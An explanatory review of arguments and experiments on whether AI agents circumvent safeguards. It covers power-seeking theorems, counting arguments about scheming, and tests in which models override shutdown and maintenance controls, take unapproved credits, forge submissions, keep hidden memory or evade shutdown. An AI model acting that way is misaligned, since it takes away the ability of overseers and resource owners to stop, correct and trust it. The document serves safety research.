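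Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, and the grid shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantilizer chooses one step at a time and ranks each step by the best result that could follow it. With three equally likely options, drawing from the top third means taking the best step every time, and seven such choices amount to a full search. Each step multiplies a probability by at most 3, but seven steps together can multiply it by 3⁷ = 2,187. The robot therefore goes up twice and pulls the plug every time. If the same *q* of one third were applied once to whole plans, the robot would deliver the box despite the press in only about 0.5% of runs.

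### Longer plans

Real agents may take hundreds of steps, which gives them more opportunities to damage a safeguard by accident. If each step has an independent 1% chance of damaging one, the chance of at least one accident in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. That is 9.6% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

A deliberate circumvention may need several particular actions in a row. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) suggests that policies for overriding an agent's own reward sensors may be comparatively rare for this reason. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and only one sequence of five disables the safeguard. In a random 100-step plan, the sequence could start at any of 96 steps, with a 1 in 100,000 chance at each. It therefore appears in about 0.1% of such plans, and in about 0.5% of 500-step plans.

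These figures apply to random behaviour. An agent that searches for a way past the safeguard has only 100,000 five-action sequences to check, and it may need to check very few if it has a good model of the safeguard.

A longer plan also gives the robot room to pull the plug. With six steps, it can reach the goal by 20 routes but has no step left for a pull. With seven steps, 2.9% of the delivering plans include pulling the plug, and with nine, 6.7% do. Extra steps raise the risk of an accident only if they expose the safeguard to new danger. Here the extra steps are pulls, which don't take the robot anywhere new, so the share of plans that cross the cable stays at 45% at every length.

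*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a version of the accident formula that doesn't require the steps to be independent. If an agent that has obeyed a constraint so far has at least a chance *ε* of violating it at each new opportunity, its chance of a violation within *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. This chance approaches certainty as *n* grows, but it can stay low if the risk at each opportunity keeps shrinking. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2%.

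Experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that the risk can also grow as a conversation gets longer. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After other conversation, the user asks it to resume but doesn't repeat the rule. When that conversation was long, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke the rule while completing such tasks in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1% when the conversation was short, or when it was long but the new request restated the rule. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent overlooking the constraint, which would make these circumventions incidental.

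### Is the risk per step constant?

Researchers have also used the convenient assumption of constant risk to model ordinary task failures. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The paper presents the data behind this model as only suggestive.

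Later analyses found that longer tasks had lower failure rates per minute than the constant model predicts, and concluded that an agent's risk falls as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't establish this, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern.

A robot's rooms could differ in a similar way. Suppose that in half the rooms the robot has a 2% chance per step of damaging the safeguard, and in the others it has no chance. The average risk at the first step is 1%, as before, but after 100 steps the robot has damaged the safeguard in 43% of runs instead of 63%. After 500 steps the figure is 50% instead of 99%. The risk appears to fall over time, although it is constant in every room, because the vulnerable safeguards fail first.

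Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. In this example, a safeguard survives a 100-step run 57% of the time. It would survive two separate runs in the same room 32% of the time if all the rooms were alike, but because they differ, it survives both 51% of the time. Zhao applied the idea to public test results for AI agents and found no model whose risk clearly fell during a task, though this conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

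Longer work also seems to make failures less consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same questions and coding tasks, and separated errors that recurred from errors that varied between runs. The varying errors made up a larger share of the total when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

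This fits the idea that long plans mainly produce incidental damage, but consistency is a poor test of whether a circumvention is incidental or targeted. A robot that always takes the same route over the cable to save time damages it consistently but incidentally. Another robot might pull the plug in only one run out of five because it finds that plan only occasionally, but it still does so deliberately, so the circumvention is targeted.

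### What moves the estimate

The measured rate of circumvention depends on at least five choices. The table shows how much each can change that rate in the grid.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Kind counted (full search, no press) | Incidental: 48% | Targeted: 0% |
| Set of plans (no press) | All 2,187 plans: 44% disable the button | The 4 that deliver and pull the plug: 100% |
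| Base distribution | All 20 routes equally likely: 45% cross the cable | Only the two routes with a single turn: 0% |
| Whether the safeguard binds (full search) | No press: 48% disable the button | Certain press: 100% |
| Strength of search (armoured cable, certain press) | One random draw: 0.18% deliver past the button | Full search: 100% |

The choice of which plans to count can determine the result in advance. The second option in that row is a deliberately absurd example, but counting only plans that succeed despite a press has the same effect when a working button would stop every plan. A reader who sees only "100% of successful plans" can't tell whether the agent had four ways to get past the safeguard or thousands.

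The 45% and 2.9% shares among delivering plans also depend on whether the base distribution favours some routes over others. If the robot learned from people who always turned just once, no route in the base distribution would cross the cable. Making "pull" much less likely at every step reduces the number of random plans that deliver past an armoured cable, but it doesn't change either share. Each of those plans contains the same three rights, three ups and one pull, so they all remain equally likely.

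These choices also affect published claims about what most plans or most goals would lead to.

### Near-identical plans

When every plan is weighted equally, the shares also depend on what counts as a separate plan. Many of the 140 delivering plans differ only in when the robot makes a pull that does nothing. If we treat those as the same plan, 24 remain: the 20 routes, plus a second version of four of them in which the robot pulls the plug. With the same robot and room, the share that cross the cable falls from 45% to 37.5%, and the share that pull the plug rises from 2.9% to 17%.

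We could group the plans further, by what happens to the button. That leaves three groups: the robot cuts the cable, pulls the plug or does neither. Two of the three disable the button, so the share is now 67%. We could instead split each "right" into a slow and a fast version, which would multiply the number of plans without adding any new way to treat the button.

Large planning problems contain many such variants. In some of the standard problems that Speck and colleagues studied, they counted more than 10¹⁵ plans no longer than the best known plan, and more than 10²¹ when they allowed plans up to 50% longer. In the planners they compared, they switched off a feature that removes actions irrelevant to the goal, because it discards valid plans. In the grid with no press, a similar feature would remove "pull", so the share of plans pulling the plug would fall to zero while the share crossing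 the cable would stay at 45%.

How plans should be grouped depends on how the agent selects them. If it draws movements at random, each sequence of movements should count separately, because a strategy with many variants is more likely to come up. If the agent first chooses between broad strategies, such as "go around the cable" and "unplug the button", and then works out the movements, it is better to count strategies. A language model that writes a short plan before acting may be closer to the second case, and its base distribution then depends on how likely it is to write down each strategy.

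Shares of 0% and 100% are less sensitive to how we count plans. When the supervisor presses the button, every successful plan disables it, whether we count 67 sequences or merge them into 13 plans or two strategies, because merging duplicates can't create an exception. Speck and colleagues also show that determining whether an action occurs in every successful plan is easier in theory than calculating the exact share of plans that contain it. For a safeguard that binds, an engineer may therefore learn more by asking whether any successful plan leaves it working than by estimating how many don't.

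## What general arguments about dangerous plans count

There are several well-known arguments that most ways of reaching an ambitious goal, or most goals an agent could have, lead to something dangerous. Each is based on a count, but what is counted differs between arguments.

### The random-plan claim

Rob Bensinger made the broadest of these claims in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that somebody could write in an existing formal language, with odds that depend on each plan's length. We know only that carrying out the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal. The essay's example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. He claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

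The essay argues that reaching such a goal usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People are potential resources, because a plan could use their bodies, food, water and air, and potential threats, because they could build a rival AI. MIRI considers the vast majority of successful plans dangerous, though not all of them. It attributes the danger to the task itself, so a plan could be dangerous even if nobody hostile, or nobody at all, wrote it.

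The claim depends heavily on counting only successful plans. Suppose that one plan in a million seizes a great many resources, and that 1% of those plans succeed, while only one in a billion of the other plans succeeds. Among a trillion plans, about 10,000 then succeed by seizing resources and about 1,000 succeed without doing so. About 91% of the successful plans are therefore dangerous, even though only one plan in a million is dangerous. If one in a million of the other plans succeeded instead, the dangerous share of successful plans would be only about 1%.

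A dangerous step can also be less common among successful plans than among all plans. In the previous section's grid, 8.2% of all plans include pulling the plug, but when nobody presses the button, only 2.9% of the plans that deliver include it. When the supervisor presses the button and the cable has armour, 100% of the plans that deliver include it. The random-plan claim therefore depends on the empirical premise that dangerous steps make an ambitious plan much more likely to succeed.

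The essay's reasons cover both kinds of circumvention. An agent that chose a plan because it removes operators who might interfere would be targeting a safeguard. An agent that chose a plan because it takes over the electricity supply to run more computers might also disable the stop button, but only incidentally. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, describes their position in terms of the second kind, summarizing it as the view that powerful AIs will kill everyone "as a side effect" of pursuing their own objectives.

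Some related statements count something other than plans. In a conversation that MIRI reproduces, Yudkowsky says that the less we trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the Solar System to end up in a random configuration, and almost no such configurations contain humans. He is counting arrangements of matter, which aren't selected for achieving a goal. Soares argues in an essay that disaster can come about in many ways, while a good outcome needs many things to go right. He concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, since a rocket launch also needs many things to go right and NASA's launches usually succeed.

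Bensinger also limits what the random-plan claim can establish on its own. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* says that people expect disaster because of many lines of evidence rather than a strict deduction. The earlier essay says that machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, but adds in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation.

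### Good answers without a motive

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about how a dangerous plan could come from a system that has no goals of its own. The system is a language model with no memory between answers and no long-term aims. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

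To write this program, the model only has to recognise that such programs exist and that this one would probably work. It doesn't need a hidden goal of becoming an agent. If the user ran the program, it might crash or place some unwanted orders. In the worst case, copies of it would improve one another until they formed a powerful agent. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling a different one.

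Veedrac gives no figures, so the story supports the random-plan claim only by showing how a search for good answers could reach a dangerous plan. The story also shows how targeting affects human review. In the main version, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, and nothing more happens. Review works here because the model's answer isn't aimed at defeating it. Veedrac says the user could not expect it to be so easy if an intelligent agent were trying to get the code run.

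### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count reward functions instead of plans. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward under that function. Their theorems compare how many reward functions make one action optimal with how many make another optimal.

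Suppose a robot can accept a shutdown, or stay on and then choose to park in the hall or the garage. Each of these three states lasts forever, so only the reward for the final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states, one to each.

| Off | Hall | Garage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
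| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six assignments. The general proof doesn't require listing them. If an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "hall" gives the hall the highest reward, so staying on becomes best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so assignments favouring shutdown can't outnumber those favouring staying on. The proof uses only this swap, so it also holds if the rewards are 100, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 1.

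Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. For every reward function, they consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to states, and require that at least as many favour one action as favour the other. The majority grows when a robot that stays on can reach more states. If it could choose among 99 parking places and all the rewards were different, staying on would be best in 99% of the assignments. Their own example is Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game immediately but a surviving player can reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions favour surviving, although most of them look nothing like the game's normal score.

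They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate *γ* sets how much later rewards count, and the average is taken over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A free choice between two states where the agent can stay permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

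If the robot has to disable its stop button to stay on, this theorem counts targeted circumvention, because the robot disables the button to reach a better final state. The theorem also leaves out most of what an agent loses by circumventing a safeguard, because the result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, where any one-off loss shrinks to nothing. In the terms used earlier, *c* is zero and *p* is one. A delivery robot that loses ten points by visiting the plug has a nonzero *c*.

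The same mathematics gives the opposite result for incidental damage. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies would tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase reduces what the agent can do later. This result comes from counting over random reward functions, which usually give different rewards to a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one. The robots that break vases and cables on the shortest route have a reward function written by a designer who cares only about the box, so both rooms get the same reward. A count over random reward functions can therefore underestimate incidental damage by agents with ordinary, narrow tasks.

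In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. They require only that an agent be "retargetable", meaning that changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The swap then applies to the parameters, so the result also covers agents that make mistakes or learn from limited experience. It still doesn't establish how likely each parameter setting is.

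### Power can be a detour

The theorem does not imply that agents usually choose the option with more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

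This can happen because power is an average over reward functions. A few reward functions under which a state is extremely good can raise its power a lot, but each counts only once when we compare how often each action is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result about where agents end up should not be used to predict every step along the way. The result applies most clearly when each option permanently rules out the other's outcomes, as shutdown does.

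### Splitting the shutdown state

The theorem's implications also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where nothing of consequence happens and which an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

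The parking robot example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the robot can choose whether its screen stays red, green or blue when it accepts shutdown. It now has three "off" states and two "on" states. If we assign five different rewards to these states, an "off" state gets the highest one in three-fifths of the possible assignments, so most assignments now favour shutdown.

Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. If agents would prefer Dreamland, designers could avoid the danger by giving them a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. The second option is much more plausible. It means that the number of available states isn't evidence that agents won't accept shutdown, though it doesn't show that they will.

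Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that their theorems don't establish this, since an agent could seek power in the theorems' sense in order to be best placed to save the whales.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow counts desires in *Instrumental Divergence*. His imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, gives every possible world a number for how well it satisfies her desires. We know nothing about these numbers, so Gallow makes three assumptions: every world has the same expected value, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and the values of different worlds are independent.

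He first distinguishes what would be valuable for Sia to *have* from what it would be rational for her to *pursue*, since pursuing something has downsides. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer act *A* to act *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*. If she has to choose once between disabling a stop button and leaving it alone, we should give each option even odds. This is consistent with the parking robot's two-thirds majority for staying on, because that majority came entirely from the robot's later choice between the hall and the garage. If a coin instead decides where the robot parks when it stays on, then with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, two of the six assignments favour shutdown, two favour staying on, and two are ties.

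With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If the values of worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, our uncertainty about how much Sia expects to like act *A* has a standard deviation of

*σ* · √(Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*)²),

where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if she performs *A*. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. Averaging over uncertain results pulls an act towards the middle, so it is less likely to be the best option (and less likely to be the worst). Gallow notes that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life, in which case this bias would favour shutdown.

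The other two biases he describes are towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that offer more choices later. The second is consistent with the work of Turner and colleagues. The first matters for safeguards that let operators rewrite an agent's goals, though philosophers dispute this bias. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

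Gallow argues that these biases at best weakly support the conclusion that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. But his even odds would mean that half of all randomly chosen agents disable safeguards such as stop buttons, which would be a very poor safety record. He shows that this figure would come from our ignorance of Sia's desires, not from any special attraction that power has for her.

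### Tarsney's four kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. He describes a situation by the *lotteries* (assignments of a probability to each possible outcome) that an agent could bring about in it. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He then asks what a "random agent" would choose. A random agent's utilities are as likely to be attached to one outcome as to another, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally.

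| What the more powerful option offers | How often a random agent picks it over the other |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Practically always |
| The same, or more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Room to improve in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

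Survival usually falls under the first or second row. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery. If it survives, it can roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. The same reasoning applies to a robot that could disable its button without giving anything up, since it could stand still afterwards.

Once disabling the button has a drawback, the first two rows usually no longer apply. A robot that goes to the corner first can't deliver the box in 20 seconds, which it could otherwise have done if nobody pressed the button, so neither option includes every lottery of the other. Tarsney says real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs, though he thinks the idealized results may still be useful approximations. Those results also show that an agent may be willing to give something up or take a risk to gain power.

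He then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent rules out one outcome and the other nine become equally likely. With the second, it picks one outcome to have probability 3/12, and the other nine each have probability 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It would then prefer the first option, worth 1 to it, to the second, worth 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It would then prefer the second option, worth 1/4 to it, to the first, worth 1/9. To predict which option a random agent would choose, we would need to know how common each type is.

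The results are more useful for predicting behaviour when agents could gain more power. An agent with *absolute* power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer anything to that. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining it, Tarsney expects the results to predict their behaviour fairly well. But the results may predict little if these systems exist alongside many other powerful agents, and seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

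Tarsney also leaves open whether an agent that gains power makes other people less safe, since it can gain power without taking it from anyone else. In his example, friends ordering a pizza together would each go along with any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

### From counts to trained systems

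*counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of these arguments. If we draw from a space with many more *X*s than *Y*s, we should expect an *X* unless we have a strong reason to expect a *Y*. The main objection is that training an AI system is nothing like drawing evenly from such a space.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) raised this objection to an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share people's aims so that it can pursue different ones later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that many goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. On a simple count, training should therefore usually produce schemers.

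Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument about arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Yet such networks learn to add, when by the same kind of count they should memorize their examples and fail at everything else. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually do better on new problems.

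Neural networks can represent the bad functions. Other researchers showed this by rewarding networks for failing on new data, which produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of networks that worked well, so ordinary training could have reached them, but it almost never does.

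Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we treated every orientation of a falling die as equally likely, for example, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners.

They were writing about scheming, but the objection applies to any inference from "most plans" or "most reward functions" to what a particular system will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad makes a similar point about swapping rewards between outcomes. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to reassign his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues themselves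 note that some reward functions are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify good ones.

This is a strong objection to treating a percentage from any of these counts as a forecast. It doesn't affect the theorems, which are about the counts themselves, and it doesn't show that trained systems are safe. A better count would weight each kind of behaviour by how readily training produces it, but nobody can yet calculate those weights for future systems. A comment on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggests improving the count by modelling training as a random draw from the *simple* networks that fit the data.

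### Training as selection for success

One reply is that training also selects for success, and the random-plan claim is about successful plans. In the addition example, many functions fitted the 992 problems, and training favoured those that could also add. But if every successful solution shares a dangerous feature, favouring some of them over others can't avoid that feature. In the grid, all the successful plans disable the button when the supervisor presses it, so an agent trained only to deliver in that situation either learns to disable the button or fails.

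Belrose and Pope's objection is therefore strongest when many successful plans leave the safeguard working, because training may well favor those plans. The objection is weakest when the safeguard limits how well the agent can do its task. Even then, designers can change what counts as success, for example by rewarding the robot for halting when someone presses the button.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that more search would lead to dangerous plans. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate *N* plans for an operation and picks the one that a second model scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large *N*, they expect the system to pick a plan that merely exploits a flaw in the second model's scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's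 managers into cancelling all surgery.

This is plausible for a system that scores written plans by their resemblance to past ones, but less reassuring for an agent that learns from results. If a robot earns its reward only when the box arrives, the reward doesn't depend on how a plan is described, and the robot earns more by unplugging the safeguard than by letting it halt the robot.

A second reply adds training to the theorem. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. Roughly, training limits what the agent values only in familiar states, so the swap still works in unfamiliar ones.

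If the parking robot had never seen the hall, the garage or a shutdown in training, all six assignments would remain possible. Few or none of the four that favour staying on would remain if training had included many shutdowns and taught the robot to value them highly. The objection that the counts ignore training altogether therefore doesn't apply to this version of the theorem, but the objection about indifference still does, because the theorem depends on an assumption about how goals are spread over the possibilities that training left open.

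### Which disagreements remain

Applied to the same kind of choice, the counts give very different results.

| What is counted | Share that favours staying on |
|---|---|
| Reward assignments, with a later choice of parking place (Turner and colleagues) | 4 of 6 |
| The same assignments, with a coin deciding (Gallow's one-off case) | 2 of 6, with 2 ties |
| Reward assignments with three "off" states (Thorstad's Dreamland) | 2 in 5 |
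| Successful plans when the supervisor presses the button (random-plan claim) | All |

All four rows can be true at once. Gallow's analysis differs from that of Turner and colleagues mainly in whether the agent gets to choose again later, and when it does, both find a bias towards staying on. The random-plan claim assumes that the plan succeeds at a particular task, so a finding of even odds across unknown desires is no evidence against it. Likewise, a theorem about reward functions is no evidence that most plans for whole-brain emulation are deadly.

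Even when everyone counts the same thing, they disagree about what training produces, and counting plans or goals more carefully can't settle that disagreement. Bensinger expects trained systems to resemble random draws more than they resemble people. Belrose and Pope expect the systems' behaviour to follow the patterns in their training data, and Thorstad expects capable systems to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst outcomes.

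The other remaining dispute is about the tasks. The random-plan claim requires that very ambitious plans rarely succeed while leaving people and their safeguards unharmed. Bensinger argues that this is true because resources are generally useful and people pose a threat, but he doesn't estimate how much more often the dangerous plans succeed. That estimate matters because changing only the success rate of the harmless plans in the trillion-plan example above moved the dangerous share from 91% to 1%.

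## Controlled tests with AI agents

Experiments can show which plans trained agents choose. The most informative ones give an agent several versions of a task that differ in one fact, such as whether a safeguard blocks the task. If the agent commonly circumvents the safeguard only when doing so helps it complete the task, it is probably using circumvention as a means. This resembles the behavioural version of the guarantee test, except that researchers compare rates over many runs instead of single decisions.

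### Seven tasks with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task has an official route and a shortcut, which the rules forbid in most versions of the task. The prompt doesn't point out the shortcut, so the agent can find it only by reading the policies, logs and tools in its workspace.

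| Task | Shortcut | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance control | Disables a control |
| Save a training run before a cost-saving shutdown | Interfere with the shutdown control | Disables a control |
| Submit an analysis before a virtual machine is retired | Interfere with the shutdown control or forge the submission | Disables a control or falsifies a record |
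| Keep a cloud service from being slowed down | Spend another team's credits without approval | Takes a resource |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an account with more privileges | Takes a resource |
| Get a ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve | Takes a resource |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for later sessions | Keeps a hidden memory |

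Only the first three tasks involve a control that stops something. A spending rule is also a safeguard because it limits what the agent may do, but it still applies to the next request after the agent breaks it, whereas a disabled shutdown control provides no protection until someone repairs it.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The automatic scorer found 84 of these, and the researchers added two after reading the runs. The rollout, virtual machine and cloud credit tasks produced 73 of the 86. The 5.1% includes runs where agents misspent credits as well as runs where they disabled controls, so it is not the rate at which agents disable safeguards.

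Every task came in eight versions, with 210 runs of each. The table shows how often the models took the shortcut. The middle counts were calculated from the published differences and the total.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Baseline, but somebody is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
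| Success is critical and the prompt adds existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

### Was the shortcut a means?

When the official route worked, the models had little to gain from the shortcut. They completed 98.9% of valid runs in the seven versions with an open route, nearly always by following it. When the route was blocked, an agent that obeyed the rule against the shortcut could not finish. The rate of shortcut use rose from 1.9% to 17.6%, as we would expect if the agents were breaking the rule in order to finish.

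That rise alone doesn't rule out accidents, because an agent whose first attempt fails works longer and tries more things, which gives it more chances to disturb a control unintentionally. The researchers had three language models examine the actions in all 86 cases, followed by a further model-assisted review. They judged 83 to be shortcuts directed at the task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut to the task in its ordinary text. There is no human-validated set of answers for checking these judgments.

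The other three cases came from the virtual machine task. In two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to tamper with anything, and the scorer apparently misclassified its commands to read files as attempts to write them. In the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the official route but moved an official file, which triggered a forgery detector.

The two versions that permit the shortcut make a cleaner comparison, because using it breaks no rule in either, so a difference in obedience can't explain the result. Agents used the shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it wasn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that in most of the 17 runs, agents took the shortcut to finish the task, but it is only weak evidence about their willingness to break rules.

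Raising the stakes made no difference, which is compatible with this reading. When the official route works, the agent has almost no chance of being stopped, so the value of finishing hardly matters. Higher stakes should matter most when the route is blocked, but none of the eight versions includes that combination.

In 82% of runs, the models did not use the shortcut, even with the route blocked. Some may have failed to find a shortcut that worked, so this version measures ability as well as willingness. In one cloud credit task, two models were both 500 credits short after using every permitted remedy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

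Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. But each model had only 21 runs with the route blocked. A model that took the shortcut in 13% of such runs, independently each time, would still have about a 5% chance of showing no cases.

In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with each of three changes, tested separately: a reminder to report obstacles, an explicit statement of the limit, and an accepted way to finish by reporting the obstacle. With the last change, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report. Giving an agent a legitimate way to stop may work about as well as telling it again what it mustn't do, though 18 runs per condition are too few to show whether one works better.

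These figures don't measure incidental damage, because the scorer checks mainly for one designated kind of shortcut in each task. If an agent accidentally broke an unrelated log while deploying software, the run would normally count as free of shortcuts.

### Shutdown resistance

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. As Thorstad describes the study, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

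An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when the instruction took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined why this happened in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user had asked for answers to the problems, but the shutdown would prevent the model from submitting them, so its two instructions conflicted, with no clear order of priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

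| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Under the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit it early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

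In the last row, the model has already submitted its answers, so a shutdown can no longer prevent it from finishing the task. Resistance disappears in this case, which suggests that the models resisted in order to finish. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, because whenever it failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, it mentioned completing the task or saving its progress.

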